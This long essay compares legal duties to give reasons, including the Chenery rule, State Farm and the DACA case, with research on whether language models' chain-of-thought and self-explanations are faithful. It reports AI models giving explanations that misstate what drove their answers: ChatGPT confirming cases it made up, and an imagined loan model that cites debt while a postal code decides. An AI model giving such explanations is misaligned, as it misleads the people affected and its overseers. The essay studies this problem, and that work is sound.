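# What legal reason-giving doctrine teaches about faithful explanations from AI systems

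## Reasons, explanations and what makes one faithful

Public bodies often have a legal obligation to explain decisions such as refusing a benefit, approving a building or repealing a safety rule. Lawyers call this the duty to give reasons. It is hard to enforce because an official can write down a respectable reason that played no part in the decision. Courts have developed rules for this problem over many decades. They look at when the official gave the reason, whether it hides another one, whether it is sound, and whose reason it is.

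Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem. A model can sort loan applications or draft a ruling and give fluent reasons for the result, but those reasons may have little to do with what produced it. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the decision. Unlike judges reviewing a minister's decision, researchers can give a model the same case again with one fact changed and see what happens.

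### Who owes reasons, and why

The scope of the duty to give reasons varies from country to country. Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2016) requires the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search systems, notes that Brazil's constitution makes a judicial decision void if it lacks reasons. In the United States, section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency that denies a written application to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the denial affirms an earlier one or explains itself. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reviews the case law in *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023). Courts have applied the section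 to a parole board, to the Drug Enforcement Administration, and to an airline's request for a refund of fees it had paid by mistake.

In English law, by contrast, public authorities owe no general duty to give reasons, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in Dover District Council v CPRE Kent (2017), but fairness can create one. The leading case, Doody, concerned prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder, whose minimum terms the Home Secretary set. Lord Mustill reasoned that a prisoner who knew only the facts of the offence and the length of the term had virtually no way of finding out whether the decision had gone wrong. In Oakley (2017), a council committee approved a football stadium on protected Green Belt land against its planning officer's advice and gave no reasons. The Court of Appeal held that the council had a duty to give them.

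Lord Justice Elias listed the benefits of giving reasons in *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), in a passage that the legal blog Public Law for Everyone quotes at length. Having to write reasons concentrates the decision-maker's mind. Reasons also let people work out whether they have grounds for a challenge, which makes review by a court easier. They support public confidence and respect a person's interest in understanding a decision about them. The Supreme Court of Canada gave a similar list in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) and borrowed a judge's phrase, the "discipline of reasons", for the effect on the writer. An American appeals court described the same effect in Roelofs (1980), a case about military discharges that ACUS cites. It said that having to give reasons releases "the clutch of unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice".

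Not all of these purposes require the stated reason to be true. Judicial control does, because a court given a false reason cannot review the actual basis for the decision. In Dunlop v. Bachowski (1975), the US Supreme Court wanted a statement full enough to reveal whether an official had acted "for an impermissible reason or for no reason at all". Disciplining the decider depends more on timing, since reasons written up a month after a decision can no longer influence it. A false reason that nobody catches supports public confidence about as well as a true one.

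The benefits of giving reasons are less certain than the judgments suggest. Ashley Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) gives the usual view, that public reasons can improve decisions, deter abuses of authority and keep officials closer to the law. But Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, observes that legal "realists" have long doubted this view and that researchers have done surprisingly little to test it. Lord Justice Sales, who agreed with the result in Oakley, worried that duties to give reasons might discourage volunteers from serving on councils and slow down planning.

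### What an American court asks of an explanation

After an American agency gives its brief statement, a court may review whether the reasons hold up. The standard comes from section 706(2)(A) in title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*. A court must set aside agency action that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful, after reviewing the whole record or the parts a party cites. This standard doesn't mention explanations. The Supreme Court added that requirement, most fully in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), which Open Casebook's *Judicial Review of Rulemaking and Agency Discretionary Policy Determinations* reprints in edited form.

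The case concerned a federal rule, Standard 208, that required new cars to have passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seatbelts. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) assumed that manufacturers would put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict a significant safety benefit and dropped the whole requirement. Insurers challenged that decision in court.

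Under Justice White's opinion, an agency must examine the relevant data and give an explanation with a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Its action will normally fail if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it or is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. The court does not ask whether it would have chosen differently, and it tolerates unclear writing as long as it can follow the agency's reasoning. But it will not fill gaps with reasons of its own. The opinion supports this limit by citing SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1947), which restated a rule from the Court's 1943 decision in the same dispute that courts must judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave when it acted.

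All nine justices ruled against NHTSA on airbags. Even if detachable belts do not work, that is a reason to rule out those belts, not airbags, and the agency had apparently given no thought to an airbags-only rule. The court split five to four on the belts. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts showed more than double the usage of manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars had ignition interlocks and their buyers were somewhat unusual, and the majority accepted that as a matter for the agency's expertise. But the agency had overlooked inertia. An automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again, so people who buckle up only some of the time would probably wear it more. NHTSA had to consider the matter again, under what American lawyers call a remand.

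Justice Rehnquist, who dissented on the detachable belts, wrote that the agency's change of view seemed to be related to the election of a president from a different party, which he thought a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing the costs and benefits. NHTSA's own statement had rested on manufacturers' plans and on predictions of belt use. If Rehnquist was right, the explanation was not fully faithful, because it left out part of what drove the decision. The majority could decide the case without finding out whether he was right, because it tested the explanation against the facts and the statute. Only the rule against relying on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider depends on what the agency actually relied on, and a court usually has to infer that from the explanation and the record.

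### Four questions about a stated reason

A reason can be sound, then, without being the real one. It helps to keep four questions apart:

- Did the decider give it at the time? A reason that first turns up in a lawyer's brief may well be a post-hoc rationalisation, which is a reason produced after a decision to defend it and which did not produce it. The UK Supreme Court quoted with approval a code of practice for councillors who go against their officers' advice: they should give their reasons before the vote and have someone record them.
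- Did it produce the decision? This one is about cause. A stated reason that hides the real one is a pretext, and courts mostly have to infer it from the circumstances.
- Is it good enough? State Farm belongs here, with its concern for relevant factors, evidence and logic.
- Whose is it? When a planning committee follows its officer's report, English courts will usually infer that the members acted for the officer's reasons. When the committee rejects the report, that inference is gone, which is part of why the committees in Oakley and Dover owed reasons of their own.

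Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In Vavilov, the Supreme Court of Canada held that "it is not enough for the outcome of a decision to be justifiable". Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the outcome, and an otherwise reasonable outcome cannot stand if it was reached on an improper basis. The Court cited its ruling in Delta Air Lines v. Lukács (2018), where it had set aside a decision because the chain of analysis was unreasonable, even though the outcome may have been reasonable.

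### How a language model comes to give reasons

A language model writes by predicting text one small piece at a time, each based on everything before it. Reasons can enter that process at different points.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its answer. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, notes that prompting for such text can improve performance on reasoning tasks. This makes sense because the model's later predictions depend on the steps it has already written. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, but it need not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of language models used to judge summaries, describes earlier work on when a chain of thought guides the answer and when it merely describes an outcome that was already determined. A reader may see no difference between the two, and the fact that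 the reasons came first doesn't show that they caused the answer.

A user can also ask for reasons after the model has answered. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that producing the reply is "simply another execution of the language model", and that the model predicts text that looks like an explanation without consulting any record of how it reached the answer. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it is outside the output it appears to explain. In one example, New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real.

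Sarkar's boldest claim is that such an explanation cannot reflect the process even in theory. This holds only if the model has no access to its earlier computation, so it seems too strong for a continuing conversation. In such a conversation, the model usually works from both the earlier text and internal values it computed while processing that text, so some trace of the original process is available. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model uses this trace when it explains itself, though Sarkar cites several studies in which models misrepresented the reasons for their own predictions.

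The user may see neither of these texts. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. Summarising adds a second source of error, since a summary can omit the decisive step from a faithful chain of thought. Even an accurate summary is unfaithful if the chain of thought was. A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own decision, before or after the answer. A summary by a different model is one step further removed, like a press officer's account of a minister's reasons.

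*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) argues that machine explanations mostly cannot do what judges want reasons to do. According to the paper, legal reason-giving makes decisions better and more just, supports due process (notice of a decision and a chance to contest it), acknowledges the human agency of both parties, and strengthens the decider's authority. Much of this depends on a person deciding more carefully because they know they will have to give reasons, and a prediction system does not respond to that pressure. The paper therefore argues that machine explanations fail at every function except strengthening authority, which they do too well, because persuasive text can lead people to accept a decision that does not deserve acceptance.

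The argument fits explanations added after a prediction, which are its main subject. It fits a chain of thought less well, because writing out the steps can change a model's answer, though not through the fear of embarrassment that can change an official's decision. People could also still use a machine's reasons to contest a decision, provided those were the real reasons.

### Faithful, plausible, justified

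*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model's explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In other work on generated text, "faithful" instead means that an output agrees with its source material. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

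Plausibility and faithfulness need different evidence. Asking a panel of readers whether an explanation is clear, sensible and well informed measures only its plausibility. Testing faithfulness generally requires intervening in the decision, for instance by changing one feature of the input and checking whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature. Wang makes a similar point about language models that explain people's choices. A model that predicts a choice correctly and explains it persuasively will do well on accuracy and plausibility, but it may still have missed what produced the choice.

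Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reviews research finding that models, much like people, tend to name some of the causes and leave out others. An explanation can be accurate about everything it mentions and still omit the factor that mattered most.

In everyday speech, "reasons" can mean either an explanation or a justification. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues define an explanation as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as arguing that the decision is right or just. They treat explanation as one part of justification, which is natural enough for an official, since the same document has to report how the decision came about and defend it. It is safer to separate the two for a model, because it can produce an excellent defence of a result it reached in some other way.

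*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* asks legal search systems to show which official acts, from enactment through amendment to repeal, give an answer its legal force. This is a demand for justification, and a model could meet it by citing the right statute even if that statute had no influence on its conclusion. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' legal reasoning, warns against treating a model's citation as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

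### A refused loan

Suppose a bank lets a language model decide loan applications. The Administrative Procedure Act does not bind a private bank, but the four questions still apply to its reasons. The model rejects an application for $10,000. Its chain of thought and the letter to the applicant both clearly state the same reason, that existing debts take 45% of the applicant's income. The figure is correct. Someone then reruns the application with much lower debts, and the model still rejects it. They restore the original debts and change the postal code, and the model approves it.

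The model gave its reason at the time, before the answer. As an argument, the reason is also good enough, because debt is relevant to repayment and the file confirms the figure. But the refusal was caused by the postal code, not the debts. The letter does not show whose reason it is. If a loan officer signed the letter without opening the file, the bank can hardly present the reason as the officer's own judgement. The applicant spends a year paying off debt, applies again from the same address, and gets the same letter.

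If the letter named the postal code instead, the explanation would be faithful but inadequate, because where people live is a poor reason to refuse them credit and can be a proxy for race. The applicant would still be better off, because they could object to the actual reason for the refusal.

A reason can be faithful and respectable and still be of no use to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* studies a setting in which a fixed system of rules makes the decision and a language model explains it. If two rules each require a refusal, an explanation that names only one of them is correct, but it gives the applicant no sign that a second reason exists. An applicant who fixes the stated problem will still be refused. American lending rules require a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, with the advice that more than four are unlikely to help. Even if a lender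 follows that guidance, an applicant with five problems could fix the four stated ones and still be refused.

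## The rule that an agency must stand on the reasons it gave when it acted

American courts follow a strict contemporaneous-reasons rule, which lawyers in the United States call the Chenery doctrine. A court judges an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency stated when it acted, and upholds the decision only if those grounds support it. The court disregards any grounds that the agency or its lawyers offered later, however good they are. An agency can therefore lose a case that it could easily have won with a different explanation. The rule depends on when a reason was given, which is among the easiest facts about a reason for a court to establish, because letters, orders and memoranda carry dates.

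### The share purchases in Chenery

The rule comes from the US Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation et al* (1943), known as *Chenery I*. The Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise. Its managers, including C. T. Chenery, submitted four plans between 1937 and 1940, and in that period bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. The last plan would have converted preferred shares into common stock of the new company. The managers had paid about $328,000 for their shares and would have received stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

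The SEC let other preferred shareholders convert their shares but required the managers to give theirs up for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the price was fair. It objected because it read a line of court decisions about trustees as forbidding managers to trade in a company's shares while they were reorganising it.

The decisions did not go that far. Two of them dealt with people who formally held property in trust for others, and another with a scheme to defraud creditors. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the SEC conceded that courts did not bar officers and directors from trading merely because of their position. It now made a better argument, that managers control the timing and terms of a reorganisation and that its own long experience of such cases justified a stern rule.

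Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that the SEC could have acted on that view, since Congress had left it free to set higher standards than the courts did. But in its order the SEC claimed only to be applying what judges had already decided. The Court judged the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and so did not uphold it.

Frankfurter had to explain why courts should review an agency more strictly than a trial judge. An appeals court affirms a judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back when the appeals court can supply the right reason itself. But it cannot do this when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found. Frankfurter compared agencies to juries because Congress had given the SEC, not the courts, the job of deciding whether this kind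 of trading harmed investors. If the Court upheld the order on that ground, it would be making the SEC's decision for it. The rule protects an agency's authority as well as the people who challenge the agency.

Justice Black and two colleagues thought the SEC had made its reasons clear enough. It had found that the plan would be detrimental to investors and had cited the old cases as support. The Court could make the SEC "use more words", Black wrote, but he could not see what they would add. The SEC later reached the same result with new reasons, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

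### Lawyers' arguments and new evidence

The late argument in Chenery came from the SEC's lawyers, and the Supreme Court addressed such arguments directly in *Burlington Truck Lines, Inc., et al. v. United States et al* (1962). Twelve small trucking companies in Nebraska relied on larger carriers to take their freight out of the state. During a dispute with the small companies, the Teamsters union got many larger carriers to refuse their freight. The small companies formed a new firm and asked the Interstate Commerce Commission for a licence to run the long-distance routes. The Commission granted part of the request. It could instead have ordered the larger carriers to stop refusing freight, but it said only that the existence of other remedies did not alter the situation.

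Before the Supreme Court, the Commission's lawyers said that such an order would not have worked. Justice White's short answer was that "the Commission did not so find". Courts, he wrote, "may not accept appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action". He added that the evidence would not have supported the finding anyway. In defending the licence, the lawyers argued that obeying an order might provoke the union into shutting the carriers down, but the Commission itself had called the carriers' fear of reprisals "greatly exaggerated".

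A challenger can also try to reopen the facts. In the Supreme Court's *Camp, Comptroller of the Currency v. Pitts et al* (1973), a group had applied to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, turned them down in a brief letter. He reconsidered and refused again, writing that he could not reach "a favorable conclusion as to the need factor" and listing the deposits of five institutions already serving the town. An appeals court found his explanation too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which both sides would present evidence from scratch.

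The Supreme Court reversed that order. It said review should focus on the administrative record, meaning the material before the agency when it decided, and not on a new record made in court. If the explanation was too thin, the court should get a fuller one from the agency, by affidavit or testimony. But the decision still had to stand or fall on the finding the Comptroller gave at the time. His letter may have been curt, but it showed his determinative reason, which was that the town did not need another bank.

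Under the rule, an agency may later explain its original reasons more fully, but it may not add new ones. The Comptroller could explain why he thought Hartsville had enough banks, but could not instead cite doubts about the applicants' honesty. The line can be hard to draw because a fuller explanation of an old reason can look much like a new reason.

### Two memoranda on DACA

That line decided the Supreme Court case *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had set up Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let people who had come to the United States as children and had no legal status apply for two years of renewable protection from deportation. Protection also made them eligible for work permits and some public benefits. About 700,000 people had this protection.

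In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme in a memorandum on the sole ground that DACA was unlawful. She relied on the Attorney General, whose view of the law bound her, and on an appeals court's ruling against a similar programme for parents. In April 2018 a federal court in Washington held that she had not explained enough, but it gave DHS 90 days to issue a new decision with a fuller explanation. In June Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote that she declined to disturb Duke's decision, and she gave three grounds for it. The first was that DACA was illegal. The second was that, even if it was legal, its legality was doubtful enough that DHS should drop it. The third was that it was bad policy, for reasons including that Congress should make such choices and that DHS wanted to signal that it enforced immigration law against everyone.

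Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a majority of five, held that an agency whose explanation has failed can either elaborate on its original reasons, without adding new ones, or make a new decision. A new decision can rest on any reasons, old or new, but the agency must follow the procedure for making one. Nielsen had left Duke's decision in place, so she had chosen to elaborate, and only her argument that DACA was illegal counted. Roberts treated doubtful legality as a separate reason, because an agency may choose to keep a policy that might be illegal but presumably must act if the policy is illegal. Nielsen's policy arguments were also excluded, because Duke's memorandum contained none.

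This left the Court with Duke's single ground, which failed in the same way as the repeal of the airbag rule in State Farm. The legal objection applied only to giving DACA recipients benefits such as work permits, and not to protecting them from deportation, which was the core of the programme. Duke could have stopped the benefits and kept the protection, and she gave no reason for ending both. She also hadn't considered that people had relied on DACA when they enrolled in degrees, bought homes and started businesses. Nielsen addressed their reliance nine months later, which was too late for the Court to take it into account.

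Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point. He read the earlier cases as requiring courts to assess the explanations of the officials who decide, and to ignore those that lawyers, judges or anyone else makes up for them. The wording of Burlington supports him. He also quoted an appeals court opinion by Judge Garland, which denied that the doctrine was "a time barrier which freezes an agency's exercise of its judgment". Nielsen ran the department and had full power to end DACA herself. Kavanaugh argued that it made little sense to reject a cabinet secretary's explanation because it came late, and then send the case back so the same department could explain itself again. He accepted that a stricter rule might suit decisions about individuals, where the fairness of the original proceeding is at stake, but he knew of no case that had used the doctrine to exclude an official explanation of a general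 policy.

Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". The Court had refused after-the-fact reasons in officials' affidavits as well as in lawyers' arguments, for instance in Overton Park (1971). He gave three reasons for insisting on a new decision. The public can respond to the agency's reasons when the decision is announced, people can trust that those reasons are not just a convenient position for a lawsuit, and courts and challengers don't have to deal with reasons that keep changing.

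Kavanaugh seems to have the better argument under the older justifications for the rule. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, defends the doctrine as a way to ensure that accountable decision-makers, not just their lawyers, have embraced the grounds for a decision, and Nielsen plainly had. Eidelson (2021), in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, agrees that the Court needed a new rationale to exclude her memorandum, and finds one in the politics of the case. Eidelson was co-counsel for some of the challengers, so this is a sympathetic reading, but it has factual support. In 2017 the White House repeatedly told the public that the law left it no choice about DACA. Nielsen instead wrote in her memorandum that she would end the programme as a matter of discretion whether or not it was lawful. Eidelson searched a database of nearly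 3,000 American newspapers for the week after she issued it and found no mention of it. The public would have been much more likely to notice a new decision on policy grounds.

### When a wrong reason does no harm

Courts are less strict in practice than Chenery suggests. The Administrative Procedure Act requires them to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means that they should not overturn a decision because of a mistake that made no difference. Judge Henry Friendly argued in 1969 that a court needs to send a case back only if there is a significant chance that the agency would have decided differently without the error. According to research by Nicholas Bagley that Eidelson cites, every federal appeals court now upholds some flawed decisions because it is confident that the agency would make the same decision again.

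Under the basic rule, the judge reads a document and tests the reasons in it. To call an error harmless under this exception, the judge must predict what officials would have done without the error, usually with no evidence except the record and the agency's own assurances.

Another exception covers results that the law compels. Suppose a statute bars anyone under 60 from a pension, and an agency refuses a 50-year-old because it wrongly thinks a form is missing. Sending the case back would achieve nothing. Frankfurter's argument in Chenery I allows this exception because it concerned orders that are valid only as an exercise of the agency's own judgment, and here the agency has no judgment to exercise. In Morgan Stanley v. Public Utility District No. 1 (2008), the Supreme Court therefore declined to fault an energy regulator for giving a different rationale for a result the law required.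 Judges still need to check that the law leaves no choice. Duke thought it left her none, but the Court found an option she had overlooked.

A newer dispute concerns how far this exception reaches when an agency interprets a statute. Under the Supreme Court's Chevron decision (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The reading was partly the agency's choice, so it made sense to hold the agency to its reasons. In Loper Bright (2024), the Court overruled Chevron and held that a statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find for themselves. If so, it is unclear why a judge who agrees with an agency's reading should care how the agency reached it.

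*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), an article by a lawyer at the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, describes how the federal appeals court in Washington raised the point in a case about a 2020 air pollution rule. The challengers argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied on the leeway that Chevron gave it, so the court could not uphold the rule simply because the EPA had read the statute correctly. Judge Henderson wrote that there was "reason to think" Chenery no longer applied to pure questions of interpretation. She did not have to decide, because the EPA had also said its reading was the best one when it issued the rule. Lower courts have taken different positions. In a case against the lender MoneyLion, a judge held that Chenery does not limit the arguments a court may consider about a statute's meaning. In Matson Navigation, Judge Moss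 noted that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions, but said that courts must still ask whether an agency would have anything left to do if the case went back to it.

The case for the exception looks strong when the only issue is what a statute means, but few disputes are that simple. A statute that permits a rule usually does not require it, so the agency still has to decide whether it wants the rule. In Chenery I, the SEC was mistaken about the law, but there was also an underlying policy choice that it had never made. The judges in the EPA case saw this difficulty, since they went on to consider whether the agency would have dropped its rule had it known that it could not rely on Chevron. They thought that unlikely, which is again a prediction about what officials would have done.

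### England and the European Union

English courts reached a similar position with a more flexible rule. The leading case is R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov (1996). A man who had moved from Greece to London with his family asked the council for housing as a homeless person, saying that they had left because of harassment. The council refused. A statute required it to give reasons, and it wrote that it was not satisfied about the harassment. When he went to court, the council's officer swore that the real reason was that the family could reasonably have stayed in their home in Greece.

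The Court of Appeal would not let the council rely on this. Lord Justice Hutchison held that a court may accept later evidence to clarify the reasons given and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, for example where someone accidentally left words out of a letter. He said the purpose of such evidence should be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". This is close to the American distinction between elaborating an old reason and adding a new one. But it leaves English judges some discretion, and it matters most where the decision-maker had a duty to give reasons, which English law does not always impose.

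Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union imposes a general duty to give reasons, requiring the Union's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a proposal for how organisations should document their decisions, summarises the case law as requiring that a statement of reasons "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution". The Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from the question whether the decision is lawful in substance. In Elf Aquitaine v Commission (2011), the Court repeated that people must in principle receive the reasons together with a decision that goes against them, and that learning the reasons later, in court, does not cure the failure.

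An American judge tests the soundness of only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. In European Union law, failing to give proper reasons at that time is itself a ground for annulling the act, even if a sound justification exists.

### Does the rule waste effort?

In 1943 Black complained that the Court was making an agency redo its paperwork, and that complaint has persisted. *Chenery Unmasked*, a law article, argues that the Court's basic mistake was to adopt a categorical rule, because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. It says judges have responded by "cheating", which has confused the law. It concludes that because judges invented the rule, they can replace it with a more pragmatic test of when a late reason is acceptable. Stack would dispute that conclusion because he thinks the rule has a constitutional basis. On his account, Congress may give an agency power only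 if the agency must state its grounds for using it.

The rule can impose a much larger burden than extra drafting. Everyone in Regents agreed that the government could end DACA, but Justice Alito objected that the courts had kept the program going for an entire presidential term without ever holding that the government could not end it.

The best reply is that, as Eidelson reports, the administration did not stick to the substance of Nielsen's memorandum after it lost, and DACA survived. The government had told the Court that there was no basis for expecting its position to change if the case went back. Kavanaugh had expected DHS to relabel the memorandum and reissue it, which he called a formality whose only practical effect would be "some delay". DHS did not do this, although it could have ended DACA for Nielsen's reasons with another memorandum and no long procedure.

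This is a single case, and in Chenery the SEC did reach the same result when it decided again. Together, the two outcomes suggest that judges should be wary of an agency's promise that it would decide the same way again, especially when the decision is unpopular. They don't show that a new decision is worth the trouble when the stakes are low and the right answer is obvious. In such cases, the harmless-error exception already gives the critics most of what they want.

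### A date and an author

A court that applies the rule learns that the agency recorded a reason when it acted, and that the reason came from someone with the authority to decide. The court doesn't learn whether that reason led the person to the decision, because an official who writes down a false reason on the day of the decision also satisfies the rule.

The rule can even exclude a reason that better explains the decision than the one the agency gave at the time. Eidelson, drawing on press investigations, describes how opponents of DACA inside the administration were already pressing policy arguments in 2017. Duke did not want her name on them, and her memorandum left them out. Nine months later, Nielsen used one of them, that leniency encouraged illegal immigration. The Court treated her policy reasons as post-hoc rationalisations, yet people in the government had held at least this one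 before the decision. Under the rule, a reason counts from when the agency states it, which may be long after someone first held it. Ermakov is a clearer example, because the officer swore that the late reason was the real one. It is fair to hold public bodies to what they told people at the time, and an official who concealed the real reason should not benefit from revealing it in court. But a judge who enforces accountability in this way may be reviewing a reason that did not drive the decision.

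Brandes finds the same limit from the technical side. He argues that a record written after a decision may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation, so the decider should write it when issuing the decision. He defines four automatic checks for such records, one of which compares the time of the record with the time of the decision, but a false record can pass all four. Even the recorded time depends on honest record-keeping. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of records or falsified them. He concludes that only evidence from outside a record can settle whether it is true. American courts look for such evidence when they suspect a pretext, as they did in Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), a case about a question that the government wanted to add to the census.

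## Whether reasoning written before an answer produced it

A language model that writes a chain of thought gives its reasons before its answer, and a saved log can prove the order. This appears to satisfy the contemporaneous-reasons rule. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Ping considers whether American agencies could rely on such text when they use AI to make decisions.

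Ping draws three requirements from the Administrative Procedure Act. The system's decisions must fit the evidence and use it accurately. The system must explain them in enough detail that a person or another model could in theory reproduce the result. And the explanation must match the steps the model actually followed, a requirement Ping bases on Chenery. Ping thinks chain of thought might one day meet these requirements. Users can easily elicit it by showing the model a worked example or adding "think step-by-step" to the request.

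Ping also has serious doubts about chain of thought, describing the method as "still in its infancy". It can make a model prone to confirmation bias, and models sometimes start reasoning correctly but change course at the last minute. They often choose badly when several valid lines of reasoning are available, which is common in complex decisions. Writing out steps reduces the number of invented facts but makes the remaining ones harder to detect, because it raises the model's confidence and some detection methods look for low confidence. Officials tend to trust automated systems too much, and a plausible explanation makes this worse.

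Ping's demand that an explanation match the real steps goes further than Chenery, which an official can satisfy with a false reason recorded in time. To meet Ping's demand, an agency would have to find out what produced the model's answer.

### Why coming first is not enough

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that most later work builds on. A model processes the whole question before it writes a word, and for an easy question that may be enough to settle the answer, so a chain of thought can precede the answer without causing it. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc, even though it is written before the answer. It resembles a lawyer's post-hoc rationalisation, except that it can't be detected by checking whether it was written after the decision.

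Suppose a benefits officer sees at once that a form has no signature, and writes two paragraphs about the rules before writing "refused". The paragraphs came first but had no effect on the decision. They could still be true if they say that the missing signature decided the matter. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and that reasoning can be unfaithful even when it does drive an answer. But when the text plays no part in the answer, we have no strong reason to expect it to be accurate.

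### Editing the reasons and running the decision again

A judge can't remove a paragraph from an official's memorandum and watch the official decide again. Researchers can do this with a model. One of the questions that Lanham and colleagues used concerned an imaginary people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% own at least four. What share of the whole population owns at least four? The model multiplied the two figures in its chain of thought and correctly chose 7.2% from five options. The researchers tampered with reasoning like this in four ways:

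- They cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the remaining sentences didn't change it.
- They planted a mistake and let the model carry on from there. With 20% in place of 24%, the model worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The mistake carried through, so the model was using the text.
- They had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. If accuracy then fell, the original wording might have held information that a human reader would miss.
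- They replaced it with rows of dots. If dots helped as much as reasons, the benefit would come from extra computation and not from what the reasons say.

The main measure is the share of answers that stay the same at each cutting point. Here is an invented example with two tasks, in which the model always writes four sentences of reasoning:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
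| Checking for a signature | 96% | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Working out a payment | 30% | 40% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

The area between a row's plotted curve and the 100% line summarises the row as one number. For the payment task, the gaps below 100% are 70, 60, 40, 10 and 0 points. The averages of neighbouring gaps are 65, 50, 25 and 5, and the average of those is about 36, so the score is 0.36. The signature task scores 0.02. A higher score means that the answers depend more on the text. A score near zero needs careful interpretation when there are only two outcomes, because a model that guessed "grant" or "refuse" before reasoning would match its later answer about half the time.

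Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Algebra problems scored 0.44, and the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Easy school science questions scored 0.02. Logic questions from China's civil service examination had the second-highest score, 0.26, although the reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. The reasoning was changing answers there while barely improving accuracy, so an agency can't use accuracy to tell whether a model relies on its reasoning. Using dots in place of the reasoning brought no gain in accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against hidden computation or hidden codes in that model.

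On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often after reasoning than the large one did. A more capable model can answer more questions without writing out its reasoning, so its answers depend on that reasoning less often.

### When the tests disagree

Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's real process, so they treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. The mistake test is especially hard to interpret. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, observe that a model may keep its answer because it detects the mistake planted in its reasoning. Most people would want it to do that, but on this test it counts as ignoring its own reasoning.

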